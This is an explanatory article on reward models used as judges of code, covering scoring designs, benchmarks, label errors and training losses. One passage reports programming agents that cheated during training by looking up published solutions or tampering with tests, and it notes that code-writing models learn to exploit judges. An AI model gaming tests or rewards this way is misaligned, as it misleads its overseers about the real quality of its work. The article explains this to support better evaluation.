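# Reward models as judges of code: scalar, custom-head, generative and reranking designs, and how they are compared

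## How a model scores a program

A reward model scores or ranks outputs by their estimated quality. Reward models became common with chatbots. People marked which of two replies they preferred, a model learned to predict those choices, and its predictions then guided the chatbot's training. A reward model for code estimates how good a program is from its text, usually without running it. An ordinary language model can do the same when prompted, and the term *code judge* covers both. Both start from a *base model*, a language model already trained on large amounts of text and code, which a developer then adapts or simply prompts to judge code.

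As an example, two answers are submitted for a small programming task. The function must take a non-empty list of whole numbers and return the largest sum of any unbroken run of one or more numbers in the list.

Candidate A:

```python
def best_run(xs):
    best = cur = xs[0]
    for x in xs[1:]:
        cur = max(x, cur + x)
        best = max(best, cur)
    return best
```

Candidate B:

```python
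def best_run(xs):
    best = cur = 0
    for x in xs:
        cur = max(0, cur + x)
        best = max(best, cur)
    return best
```

A *candidate* is one program offered as an answer to a task. For the list 2, −5, 4, 1, both candidates correctly return 5. For −3, −1, −2, the right answer is −1, but B returns 0 because its running total starts at zero and never drops below it. B fails only when every number in the list is negative.

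A and B, together with a label marking A as the better one, form a *preference pair*. For *CodeScaler*, a reward model for code, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took the labels from tests. A solution counted as good if it passed every test and bad if it failed any. They also used solutions written for a different problem as bad examples. Under the pass/fail rule, A and B become a preference pair only if some test contains an all-negative list. Otherwise both count as good and the pair never enters the training data.

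*Preference accuracy* is the share of preference pairs in which the judge ranks the candidate labelled better first. Random guessing gives 50%. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) uses it as the main measure on a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages. Only the order within each pair counts, so a judge that scores A at 0.75 and B at 0.60 gets the same credit as one that scores them at 0.99 and 0.01.

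### What the score is for

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), groups the uses of reward models by the stage at which they are applied. When a trained model is answering questions, the simplest use is *best-of-N*, which generates N candidates for a task and keeps the one the judge scores highest. If A and B are the only candidates, N is 2, and the user gets a faulty function if the judge misses the bad starting value.

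In reinforcement learning, the score becomes the reward. The model that writes programs generates many of them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A judge that regularly scores B above A does more damage here, because training pushes the writing model towards programs like B and whatever else the judge overrates.

The last use is data filtering, where a judge removes poor examples before training starts. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, tried this on long tasks whose specifications leave much open. A judge inspected the generated codebase to select training data, and its selection worked better than a random sample with the same amount of data. The team also discarded tasks with unclear instructions or with tests that did not match the instructions. Reinforcement learning on the remaining tasks gave better results on two benchmarks and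 about the same on a third.

### Why judge code that one could run

*Execution feedback* is a signal obtained by running a program, usually against tests. For A and B, it shows which program is correct, provided the tests include an all-negative list. A judge model has to find the fault by reading the code. Using a model therefore needs a justification, and there are several in the literature.

One limit on scoring programs with tests is the supply of suitable problems. A test needs a known right answer, and problems with carefully checked tests come mostly from programming contests. Zhu and colleagues used a set of 24,000 such problems. Other sets have over 400,000 problems each, but software generated their tests too. Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with test results as the reward. It averaged 37.0% on four coding benchmarks after training on the contest problems,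 and 33.5% and 35.4% after training on two of the larger, synthetic sets.

Human-written tests can also be flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects, graded by hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a valid repair without a function of that name fails on import. The auditors chose tasks that models found hard, so this percentage can't be applied to the whole set, but even if every other task were sound, about 82 of the 500 would be flawed. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor but later withdrew the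 recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports a second audit, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. Some of their tests are too strict, while others check too little and would let incomplete repairs such as candidate B pass.

Much code cannot run on its own, but a reward model can still score it as a fragment. Paul and colleagues point out that code without outside dependencies is rare in practice, and that in languages such as Rust, Go and Swift, which compile a whole module at a time, most code cannot be tested in isolation.

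Tests of correctness leave out some qualities of a program. A third candidate that tries every possible start and end point of the run, for example, returns the right answer every time but becomes very slow on long lists. Paul and colleagues distinguish functional correctness, execution efficiency, memory efficiency, readability and maintainability, and security. They tell their judge which of these to assess through a *criteria prompt*, a short text placed before the program. Timings are noisy unless the program runs in a tightly controlled environment, and readability has no equivalent measure. Static analysers scan code for known patterns, but they miss security weaknesses that depend on how the surrounding system uses the code.

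Even a sound set of tests gives little information about each program. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, a reward model for software repair, stress that a pass-or-fail result cannot separate two attempts that both pass, or two that both fail, whereas a continuous score can.

Execution has a clear advantage over a model judge because a test result records what the program did, while a judge's score is an estimate. The Qwen Team calls test results the most reliable reward for software repair and compares the options by the resources they need, how much of the user's intent they capture, and how well they resist being gamed. Tests need few resources and are fairly hard to game, but they capture little of the user's intent. Model judges capture more of it, but a code-writing model learns to exploit them as it improves.

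*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) shows how a judge can obscure a real difference between models. The study compares versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, including one trained on test results and one trained on a stronger language model's verdicts. A task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The versions' scores stayed clearly apart when success was determined by running the code, but when a judge decided, the gap had almost vanished by 128 attempts. Under this rule, one mistaken approval among 128 attempts is enough to count a failed task as solved, so a judge's rare errors affect the score more as the number of attempts grows.

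A reward model can beat tests as a training signal, but not all do. On the contest problems, training with test rewards brought the 8-billion-parameter model to 37.0%. Zhu and colleagues got 29.3% with Skywork-Reward, a general-purpose reward model, 33.2% with AceCodeRM, which was built for code, and 38.6% with their own CodeScaler. On a 14-billion-parameter model, CodeScaler scored 4.2 points higher than test rewards. CodeScaler still depends on tests, because it learned its preferences from the results of good tests and extends those results to new programs. A syntax check also ran before CodeScaler scored each program, and any program that failed it got zero reward.

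Programming agents can pass tests by cheating. In the Qwen Team's training runs, they looked up published solutions or tampered with the tests. Adding a judge of task quality and a monitor of the agents' behaviour cut the share of tasks solved by cheating from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

The most useful experiments combine tests with a model's score. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) generated 26 candidate repairs for each SWE-bench Verified task and compared ways of picking one. Selecting by generated tests alone or by a model alone levelled off at 42–43% of tasks solved. Combining the two reached 51%, while perfect selection would have reached 64.4%. The two methods failed in different ways, as the tests often did not distinguish between candidates and the model relied on style and the agent's own commentary. Shum and colleagues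 found a similar benefit in reinforcement learning, where their agent reached 51.8% on the same benchmark when trained with tests alone and 54.8% with tests plus a judge's score. Training with the judge alone gave faster early progress but a weaker final result. On four other benchmarks, though, the judge alone and the tests alone ended within 1.3 points of each other, and the combination scored highest on each.

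When trustworthy tests exist, there is little reason not to run them. A reward model is useful for judging code that the tests cannot check and differences between programs that the tests do not settle.

### Two choices that define a judge

A developer building a reward model must first choose how to get a score out of a language model. Such a model normally ends in a layer that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

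- The developer can replace that layer with a new one that returns a single number. If the vector *h* is the model's internal state after the last token of the program, the score is *r* = *w*·*h* + *b*, where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. This is a *scalar reward model*. It usually learns from preference pairs through the Bradley–Terry loss, which pushes the better candidate's score above the other's. The numbers have no fixed scale: 3.1 for A and 2.4 for B means only that A is ahead. A *custom head* is an added layer that returns more than one number, for instance one for each quality.
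- The developer can leave the model as it is and let it write its assessment, with or without reasoning first. This is a *generative judge*. It may write "8 out of 10", a *text score*, or name the better program. Whole-number ratings are coarse, and A and B can easily both get an 8.
- Or the developer can ask a yes-or-no question and look at the probabilities behind the answer.

That last option gives a *token-probability score*. Shum and colleagues prompt their model to answer YES if an attempted repair solves the problem and NO if it does not, and compute

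*r* = *P*(YES) / (*P*(YES) + *P*(NO)).

The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. If the model gives YES a probability of 0.60 and NO 0.20 for candidate A, the score is 0.75. If it gives 0.45 and 0.30 for candidate B, the score is 0.60. The written answer would be YES for both, which would hide the difference between the programs. Jain and colleagues use the same formula.

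The second choice is how many candidates the judge takes in at once. A *pointwise* judge scores A without B in its input, so the score can still be used when a third candidate is added. A *pairwise* judge takes both together, which puts the two different starting values side by side. Ranking a longer list this way takes repeated comparisons, ten for five candidates if every pair is compared, and the results may be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A. A *listwise* judge takes the whole list. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trains judges that receive two to five programs, exactly one of them fully correct, then write out their reasoning and give the number of the best one. To get a full ranking, it runs the same judges on every pair and counts wins, so one trained model can be used as both a listwise and a pairwise judge.

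A widely used classification divides reward models in a similar way. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the DeepSeek-GRM models, calls a reward model *scalar* if it returns only a number, *generative* if it returns only text from which one extracts the reward, and *semi-scalar* if it returns both a number and text. CLoud, for example, is semi-scalar because it writes a critique and an added layer then produces the number. The DeepSeek paper also classes token-probability scores as semi-scalar. This label fits a judge that answers only YES or NO slightly awkwardly, since its text is one token long. It fits even less well under the definition in Wu's (2025) survey, *Sailing by the Stars*, where semi-scalar models usually have two output layers, one for the number and one for the critique.

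The DeepSeek paper combines these classes with a second division, into pointwise and pairwise models, based on their output. Liu and colleagues call a model pointwise if it gives each answer its own score, even when it sees all the answers at once, and pairwise if it picks a single winner, usually out of two. DeepSeek-GRM itself can take several answers in one prompt and write a rating for each, which makes it pointwise under this definition. If models are instead classified by the number of candidates in their input, DeepSeek-GRM is listwise, and is pointwise only when it gets a single answer.

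The term "reranker" is similarly confusing because it has two meanings. It can mean anything that orders several candidates for the same task so that one can choose the best, or it can mean a particular design, a model that takes in the whole list and returns an order or a winner. Any judge in this section can rerank in the first sense. CodeScaler does it by scoring programs one at a time and sorting the scores. Jain and colleagues do it with YES and NO probabilities, and also with a test-based method that uses no judge. A comparison of "rerankers" with "scalar reward models" may therefore be comparing a task with a design, and the same model could belong to both groups.

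The table classifies known models by the two choices. Several come from work on tasks other than code. ArmoRM is a chat reward model that predicts scores for several attributes and combines them. PairRM takes two answers and returns one number whose sign shows which is better. LLM-as-a-Judge is the common practice of asking a general language model which of two answers is better. Generative Verifiers check mathematics by reasoning in text before the Yes-or-No reading.

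| How the score is read | DeepSeek-GRM term | One candidate | Two candidates | A list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added layer, one number | Scalar | CodeScaler, AceCodeRM, Skywork-Reward, Themis-RM | PairRM | – |
| Added layer, several attributes | Scalar | ArmoRM | – | – |
| Added layer after a written critique | Semi-scalar | CLoud | – | – |
| Token probabilities | Semi-scalar | SWE-RM, the R2E-Gym verifier, Generative Verifiers | Probability of the token that names the better answer | – |
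| Text | Generative | DeepSeek-GRM with one answer | LLM-as-a-Judge, the Aletheia judges when ranking | The Aletheia judges when choosing, DeepSeek-GRM with several answers |

The designs marked with dashes are still possible. For instance, a judge that outputs the number of the best of five programs also assigns a probability to each number, and a developer could use those probabilities as scores.

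## Test sets for code judges

Preference accuracy measures how often a judge agrees with a label, so wrong labels can lower a good judge's score or raise a poor one's. For code, labels come from tests, deliberately inserted bugs, measured run times, changes that developers merged into real projects, or agreement among language models. Each source introduces its own errors, and large test sets combine several sources.

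### Where the labels come from

Tests are the most common source, used for CodeJudgeBench and the Aletheia test set among others. The main risk is a fault that no test reaches, as can happen with candidate B. *SWE-Proof* (2026) adds a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the code must do, to all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and some from SWE-bench Pro. The tasks' hidden tests missed around a quarter of the defects that formal verification caught.

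A program can also pass its tests for the wrong reason. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) points out that a security patch may pass by disabling the vulnerable feature, or by treating the one input known to cause the crash as a special case. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) look at each patch and then write tests for the requirements it may violate. They keep only the tests that the known correct patch passes.

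Sometimes the tests never run. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) audited pairs that Jin and Chen had released for an earlier study. Some came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Each MBPP test put its checks in a function that was never called, so all 533 reference programs passed, as did 252 programs labelled buggy. Once Farrag called the checks, 507 reference programs passed and no buggy ones did.

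Injecting bugs into working programs avoids the need to find faulty ones. HumanEvalPack does this by hand, using solutions in several languages to the 164 small programming exercises in HumanEval. However, the edit may be harmless, or the original program may already be wrong. Farrag's audit found that the second problem was larger. Of 424 supposedly correct programs that had passed the strongest public tests, 79 were defective. Many of the faults in Java translations were specific to the language, such as integer overflow.

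Such errors invalidate fewer preference pairs than these figures suggest. If the reference has a small flaw and the buggy version has the same flaw plus another, the order within the pair is still right. On HumanEvalPack, the best model that Paul and colleagues tested agreed with the label on 627 of 628 pairs, which would be very unlikely if many pairs were in the wrong order.

Efficiency labels come from timing both programs in a pair. Noise can reverse a small difference, and the result holds only for the inputs used, since a method that is faster on short lists may be slower on long ones. Paul and colleagues took training pairs from two collections of timed programs only if one program was at least five times as efficient as the other. This wide margin makes the labels more reliable but excludes close cases.

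A *commit* is a recorded change to a project's files. Some test sets pair the code before and after a commit and label the later version as better. These pairs contain realistic code and cover qualities that tests cannot measure. But a commit may fix one thing and break another, its message may describe it wrongly, and the improvement may depend on files that are not included in the judge's input.

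Agreement among language models can filter out some of these cases, but models make the same mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested three fairly small judges on programs that had failed hidden tests. Individually, the judges accepted 45%, 60% and 26% of the programs. If their errors were independent, all three would accept about 7% of the programs (0.445 × 0.600 × 0.257). The actual figure was 16%, with a 95% interval of 12% to 22%. Stronger models should make fewer errors, but a unanimous vote is still weaker evidence than it would be if the judges' errors were independent.

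### RewardBench and RM-Bench

*RewardBench* (2024), one of the first test sets for reward models, covers chat, safety and reasoning. Its code pairs come from HumanEvalPack in six languages. Models of the time already judged most of these pairs correctly, so few were left to tell good judges apart. ArmoRM scored between 92.1% and 98.2% depending on the language, and a 3-billion-parameter coding model scored between 86.6% and 92.7%. One 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 90% or more in every programming language, even though it got only 55.7% on the mathematics pairs, close to guessing.

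*RM-Bench* (2024) made the comparison harder by generating both answers in a pair with the same model, GPT-4o, so that a judge cannot succeed by favouring the output of a stronger model. It also includes versions of each answer in different styles, to check whether judges prefer a wrong answer when it is more polished. The code part has only 228 samples, according to *RM-R1* (2025). If a judge gets 70% of 228 independent pairs right, the 95% confidence interval is about 6 points either way.

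### Themis-CodeRewardBench

Paul and colleagues released Themis-CodeRewardBench in May 2026. It has 8,866 pairs from 19 subsets, in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. Existing datasets covered correctness well but had little on other criteria in most languages, so the team filled the gaps with data from commits.

| Criterion | Pairs | Of these, from newly mined commits |
|---|---|---|
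| Functional correctness | 4,778 | 825 |
| Execution efficiency | 1,309 | 238 |
| Memory efficiency | 289 | 252 |
| Readability and maintainability | 1,499 | 1,371 |
| Security | 991 | 769 |

The team mined a public archive of GitHub, the code-hosting site, for commits that changed a single file in an openly licensed project. It used language models to generate search terms for each criterion, such as "memory leak" or "sql injection". It then trained a small classifier for each criterion on the commits these searches found, and used the classifiers to find more. The team kept only commits from June 2019 to January 2021 that nobody had reverted and that belonged to a merged *pull request*, a proposed change that a project accepts after review. Projects also needed at least 15 stars, 5 contributors and 10 reported issues.

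Several language models then checked the remaining commits. Each model was given the old file, the new file and the commit message, with a warning that the message might be wrong. It rated from 1 to 5 how much the change improved the code on the criterion and how specific the change was to that criterion. The team used the models' consensus to discard commits that had several purposes or no clear one.

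A commit has no task description, so a language model also wrote one for each pair, in styles such as a search query, a forum question or a contest problem. The model was instructed to write tasks equally likely to lead a developer to either version, which keeps the task from giving away the answer.

The label on a commit pair thus depends on a developer's decision, the project's acceptance of the commit and agreement among several models. Combining them is better than using any one alone, but requiring the models to agree removed improvements they failed to recognise. The remaining pairs are therefore probably easier for judges built from similar models than a random sample of good commits would be.

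### Which pairs are hard

The correctness pairs come from six subsets, and a judge's accuracy can vary greatly between them. The table shows preference accuracy in per cent for four scalar reward models: CodeScaler, with 8 billion parameters; Nemotron and Athene, two general-purpose models with 70 billion each; and Themis-RM-32B, the largest model that Paul and colleagues trained. The last row is computed from the other rows.

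| Subset | Pairs | CodeScaler-8B | Nemotron-70B | Athene-70B | Themis-RM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalPack: bugs inserted by hand | 628 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 99.8 |
| DebugEval: contest solutions, buggy and fixed | 724 | 97.5 | 97.9 | 96.0 | 98.3 |
| MDEval: hand-annotated bugs modelled on GitHub code | 134 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| RunBugRun: repairs of contest submissions | 2,430 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 85.0 | 92.0 |
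| Commits that fix bugs | 825 | 75.9 | 75.8 | 79.9 | 93.2 |
| MBPP+Fix (Hard): partly correct programs | 37 | 43.2 | 56.8 | 56.8 | 89.2 |
| All correctness pairs | 4,778 | 87.4 | 88.8 | 87.7 | 94.3 |
| All except RunBugRun | 2,348 | 89.3 | 89.4 | 90.5 | 96.6 |

Most scalar models in the full comparison score above 94% on HumanEvalPack, which leaves little room to measure differences between them. Commit pairs are much harder for every model except those trained on similar data. The larger AceCodeRM, with 32 billion parameters, scores 97.9% on HumanEvalPack but 43.2% on commit pairs, which is worse than guessing. Code in Themis-CodeRewardBench is longer and more complex than in the earlier test sets, and a commit pair may differ by a few lines in a long file.

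In each MBPP+Fix (Hard) pair, the worse program passes most but not all of the tests, like candidate B. Of the 51 models compared, 32 score below 50% on this subset. With only 37 pairs, many of those scores could be due to chance, but UltraRM-13b chose the better program in only 6, which is unlikely to be chance. Paul and colleagues list the subset's programs as a mixture of human-written and model-generated code. A bias towards one style could produce such low scores, though nobody has shown that it does.

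### How composition and sample size affect the score

The overall score on Themis-CodeRewardBench counts every pair equally, so large subsets dominate it. RunBugRun supplies 27% of all pairs and just over half of the correctness pairs. A 10-point improvement on RunBugRun raises a judge's overall score by 2.7 points, while the same improvement on the partly correct programs raises it by 0.04 points.

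This is enough to change a ranking. Nemotron is ahead of Athene on correctness, 88.8% to 87.7%, but without RunBugRun Athene leads by 90.5% to 89.4%. Neither order is wrong. One gives more weight to contest repairs and the other to commits, and a developer who wants a judge for everyday project code has reason to prefer the second. Across all five criteria, Athene leads by 2.8 points when every pair counts equally and by 6.0 when every criterion does. (The project's web page, also by Paul and colleagues, prints the overall scores of these two models the wrong way round. The subset scores agree with the paper.)

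Small subsets have a different problem. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent pairs, the usual 95% interval extends on each side by about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 37, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.24 / 37) = 0.158, or about 16 points. A judge that scores 60% on the partly correct programs could therefore have a true accuracy from 44% to 76%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. On the 2,430 RunBugRun pairs, the margin for the same score would be about 2 points. Vul4J, one of the security subsets, has only eight pairs, so each pair moves the score by 12.5 points.

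Even these intervals are too narrow when pairs are related. The 628 HumanEvalPack pairs cover at most 164 exercises in five languages, and a judge that errs on an exercise in Java will probably err on it in Go. The MBPP pairs in Farrag's audit overlap even more heavily, with 533 pairs covering only 91 tasks. Farrag therefore calculated intervals over groups of related tasks. The published scores for Themis-CodeRewardBench have no intervals, and a small lead on one subset should carry little weight.

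### Ranking by the number of tests passed

A preference pair has only two levels of quality, whereas *Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) turns HumanEval and MBPP into ranking problems with up to five solutions per task. The researchers had GPT-4o write correct and deliberately faulty solutions, ran the existing tests and scored each solution by the share it passed. They then picked solutions with scores spread as evenly as possible between the worst solution and the reference solution, which passes every test. Two of the four resulting test sets, HE-R+ and MBPP-R+, use extended tests, averaging 764 and 109 per task. The original MBPP has three tests per task, which leaves little room for different scores.

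This format allows a direct comparison between reward models and tests written by a language model. The language model wrote ten tests per task without seeing the answers, and each solution's score was the share of tests it passed. The table shows how often, in per cent, each method put the best solution first and the worst last. Random ordering of five solutions would give 20%.

| Method | HE-R+: best first | HE-R+: worst last | MBPP-R+: best first | MBPP-R+: worst last |
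|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 79.1 | 80.7 | 68.5 | 73.9 |
| Tests written by o3-mini | 88.2 | 84.0 | 79.9 | 80.1 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 77.4 | 53.5 | 74.9 | 39.2 |
| Nemotron4-340B-Reward | 76.2 | 59.2 | 75.1 | 46.0 |

The reward models are about as good at finding the best solution as tests from an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model, slightly worse on one set and better on the other. Tests from o3-mini, a reasoning model, beat both. Using more tests can also help. DeepSeek-R1's score on HE-R+ rose from 83.8% with ten tests to 91.6% with more, but its score on MBPP-R+ levelled off.

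The reward models do much worse at identifying the worst solution. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the order of incorrect programs may be partly subjective. Candidate B, for example, scores 0.9 if one test in ten uses an all-negative list and 0.5 if five do, so the ranking of faulty programs depends on which inputs the test writers chose. Generated tests have an advantage in ranking these programs because, like the label, they measure the share of tests passed, while a reward model may reasonably score one fault as worse than another. The best-first column is the fairer comparison and the one that matters for best-of-N selection.

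### Verdicts on single programs

Rankings and pairwise comparisons don't show where a judge sets the threshold between acceptable and faulty code. A judge could score the better program higher in every pair and still reject half of all correct programs. Test sets from the second half of 2026 measure this by showing the judge one program at a time. In Mahmud's *RTLReviewBench* (2026), the judge sees a specification and one Verilog hardware design, then labels the design correct or buggy, or abstains. The designs come in matched pairs, in which one design passes a simulation and the other fails. An audit removed 6 of the 120 pairs because their labels depended on quirks of the simulator. According to Farrag's summary, twelve current models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

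Label errors do more harm in this format, because a judge that rightly rejects a program with a hidden flaw is marked wrong if the program is labelled "correct". Farrag had six current models review short Python and Java programs and give only a verdict. The models rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct after the first audit, but 3.7% after Farrag used counterexamples to correct the labels again. The second figure is probably somewhat too low. Farrag looked for hidden defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected, so faulty programs that every model accepted could keep their "correct" label. Even so, many of the apparent false alarms were real bugs.

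### Contamination

A test set is contaminated when its contents were in a model's training data. HumanEval and MBPP date from 2021, and copies of their reference solutions are easy to find online. A judge trained on those copies could rate the reference solution higher without detecting the bug in the other program, and its measured accuracy would then overstate its ability to judge code.

Paul and colleagues took several steps to keep their training data separate from Themis-CodeRewardBench. The training commits date from before March 2019 and come from different projects. The team also removed any training example whose prompt shared a run of 13 words with a prompt in its own test set, RewardBench, RM-Bench or two other test sets. This filter compares only prompts, and a language model wrote the prompts for the commits, so two copies of the same code could have quite different descriptions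 and pass the filter. These steps also don't cover the base model's training data. Themis-RM is built on Qwen3, which was released in 2025, when the test commits had been public for years. The merged version of a file is usually the one that stays in the project, so it may appear more often in Qwen3's training data than the other version.

Training data can also resemble the test set without overlapping with it. Themis-RM was trained on about 127,000 commit pairs produced by the same mining process as the test commits, so part of its lead may come from that similarity. As a rough check, its scores on mined commits can be compared with its scores on pairs from other sources. On the mined commits for readability and maintainability, Themis-RM-32B beats Athene by 90.2% to 77.5%. On 128 maintainability fixes from another dataset, verified with the static analyser CodeQL, the scores are 59.4%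 and 53.9%, a gap too small to mean much with so few pairs. A general-purpose model with 1.8 billion parameters scores highest on those fixes, at 67.2%. There is therefore little evidence that Themis-RM-32B's advantage in maintainability extends beyond mined commits. Its advantage in security does, since it leads by 15 points on 173 security pairs from outside the mining process, close to its lead on the mined security commits.

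## Scalar reward models

When Paul and colleagues tested existing judges on Themis-CodeRewardBench, the most competitive were all scalar reward models, as is their own Themis-RM. These models produce their single number in much the same way, so they differ mainly in the source of their preference pairs and in what developers add to the basic training loss.

### From tokens to one number

The input is the task followed by a candidate program, usually formatted as a chat in which a user sets the task and an assistant answers with code. A tokenizer splits this text into tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and its layers repeatedly update each vector using the tokens before it. As a result, only the last token's vector can reflect both the task and every line of the program.

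The added layer multiplies each entry of this last vector by a trained weight and sums the results. Suppose the vectors had only three entries, the weights were 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, and there was no added constant. If candidate A's last vector is (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), its score is 0.2 − 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.2. If candidate B's is (1.0, −1.5, 0.5), its score is 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.4.

The added layer is far too small to detect a bug on its own, so developers usually train the whole model with it so that the last vector contains information about quality. Scoring takes little compute because the judge processes the input in a single pass and generates no text. Long inputs can be a problem, though. The example code in Project Themis' model documentation page, *Themis RM 8B*, cuts off the input at 4,096 tokens, which was also the limit in the main training stage, so a bug after that point cannot affect the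 score.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

A preference pair records which program is better but not by how much, so there is no target number to train towards. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, avoids the need for one. It gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. In the form that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives, the strength is exp(*r*), where *r* is the score:

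*P*(A beats B) = exp(*r*A) / (exp(*r*A) + exp(*r*B)) = σ(*r*A − *r*B), with σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)).

The loss for a pair is −ln *P*, where *P* is the predicted probability that the program labelled better wins. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference of 0.8 gives A a 0.69 probability of winning. The loss is 0.37 if the label favours A, but 1.17 if it favours B, because *P* is then 0.31.

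Training lowers the loss by raising the score of the program labelled better and lowering the other's. The strength of this push is 1 − *P*, which is 0.31 here. It falls to 0.007 once A leads by 5 points, so pairs that the model already orders correctly and confidently have little further effect. If the model puts A ahead by 5 points but the label wrongly favours B, the push is 0.993. Wrong labels therefore have the most influence on pairs that the model would otherwise confidently get right.

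The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4, which also differ by 0.8, give the same loss of 0.37. Adding a constant to every score for a task therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ between tasks. A model may score all answers to one task near 20 and all answers to another near −5. This doesn't affect best-of-N selection, which compares answers to the same task. But the loss provides no basis for a fixed pass mark, such as accepting every program that scores above 3, or for comparing raw scores from two models.

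Score gaps are also hard to compare across models, since a gap of 0.8 can be large in one model and trivial in another. When the scores are in the right order, doubling both lowers the loss, from 0.37 to 0.18 in the example, so training spreads them further apart. How far they spread depends on how often the labels conflict and how long training lasts.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the free constant causes trouble when developers combine several reward models. Suppose a cautious developer uses each program's lowest score from any model. One model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, while another scores A at 101 and B at 103. The lowest scores are 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so the second model's preference for B has no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that keeps the two scores in a pair centred on zero, and Paul and colleagues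 later adopted it for Themis-RM.

An alternative is to train the model to predict a rating directly, which fixes the scale. For code, the rating could be the share of tests passed. The two methods need labels in different formats, so according to Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, there was little evidence that either beats the other on matched data.

### AceCodeRM

AceCodeRM comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Its training data required tests for far more problems than programming contests supply, so *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write the tests. GPT-4o-mini turned about 124,000 entries from existing Python datasets into contest-style questions and proposed around 20 tests for each.

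Many of these tests were wrong. To filter them, the team had a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, write one solution per question and deleted every test that this solution failed. It then dropped questions with fewer than five remaining tests, leaving 87,149 questions with about 16 tests each. The filter relies on the stronger model's solution being correct. If that solution started its running total at zero, as candidate B does, the team would delete any correct test with an all-negative list, and B would pass all the remaining tests.

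Zeng and colleagues then sampled 16 programs per question from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the base model of the smaller reward model. Two programs became a preference pair if the better one passed more than 80% of the tests and led the other by more than 40 percentage points. The worse program also had to pass at least one test, because many programs that passed none had only a small syntax error or a missing package. About 307,000 pairs from 46,618 questions met these conditions.

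The wide margin in pass rate protects against noisy tests but excludes near misses. If one test in ten uses an all-negative list, A passes every test and B passes 90%, so they never form a pair. B can even be the better program in a pair if the other passes only 40%.

Zeng and colleagues tested the judges with best-of-N on HumanEval, MBPP and two other sets of coding problems. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved with N = 64. The score for an average attempt is what random selection would give, and a greedy attempt always takes the most probable next token.

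| Writing model | Average attempt | Greedy attempt | AceCodeRM-7B selects | AceCodeRM-32B selects | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.4 | 24.8 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.4 | 40.9 | 49.3 | 49.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 51.0 | 55.2 | 57.8 | 59.2 | 78.9 |

The 7-billion-parameter judge closes 43% of the gap between random and perfect selection for Mistral, 36% for Llama and 24% for Qwen2.5-Coder. The figure is lowest for Qwen2.5-Coder even though the training programs came from that model, probably because weaker models make more obvious mistakes. On HumanEval, selecting from Qwen2.5-Coder's 64 attempts gave 90.9%, slightly less than the 91.5% from one greedy attempt.

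Zeng and colleagues tried AceCodeRM-7B's scores and all-or-nothing test results as separate rewards in reinforcement learning. They report average gains of 2.1 points for a general 7-billion-parameter model and 0.7 for its coding version. In later experiments by Zhu and colleagues, AceCodeRM did worse than test rewards on both the 8-billion-parameter and the 14-billion-parameter model, though by only 1.0 point on the larger one.

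### CodeScaler

Zhu and colleagues built CodeScaler by adapting Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose scalar reward model, to code. To collect programs, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 24,000 contest problems with test results as the reward. They kept the programs it wrote between training steps 100 and 250, which varied widely in quality, and formed 52,574 pairs from them.

They also augmented about 30% of the samples with pairs whose worse program solves a different problem. Without such pairs, a judge might learn to recognise tidy, plausible code without checking that it fits the task, and a code-writing model could exploit that.

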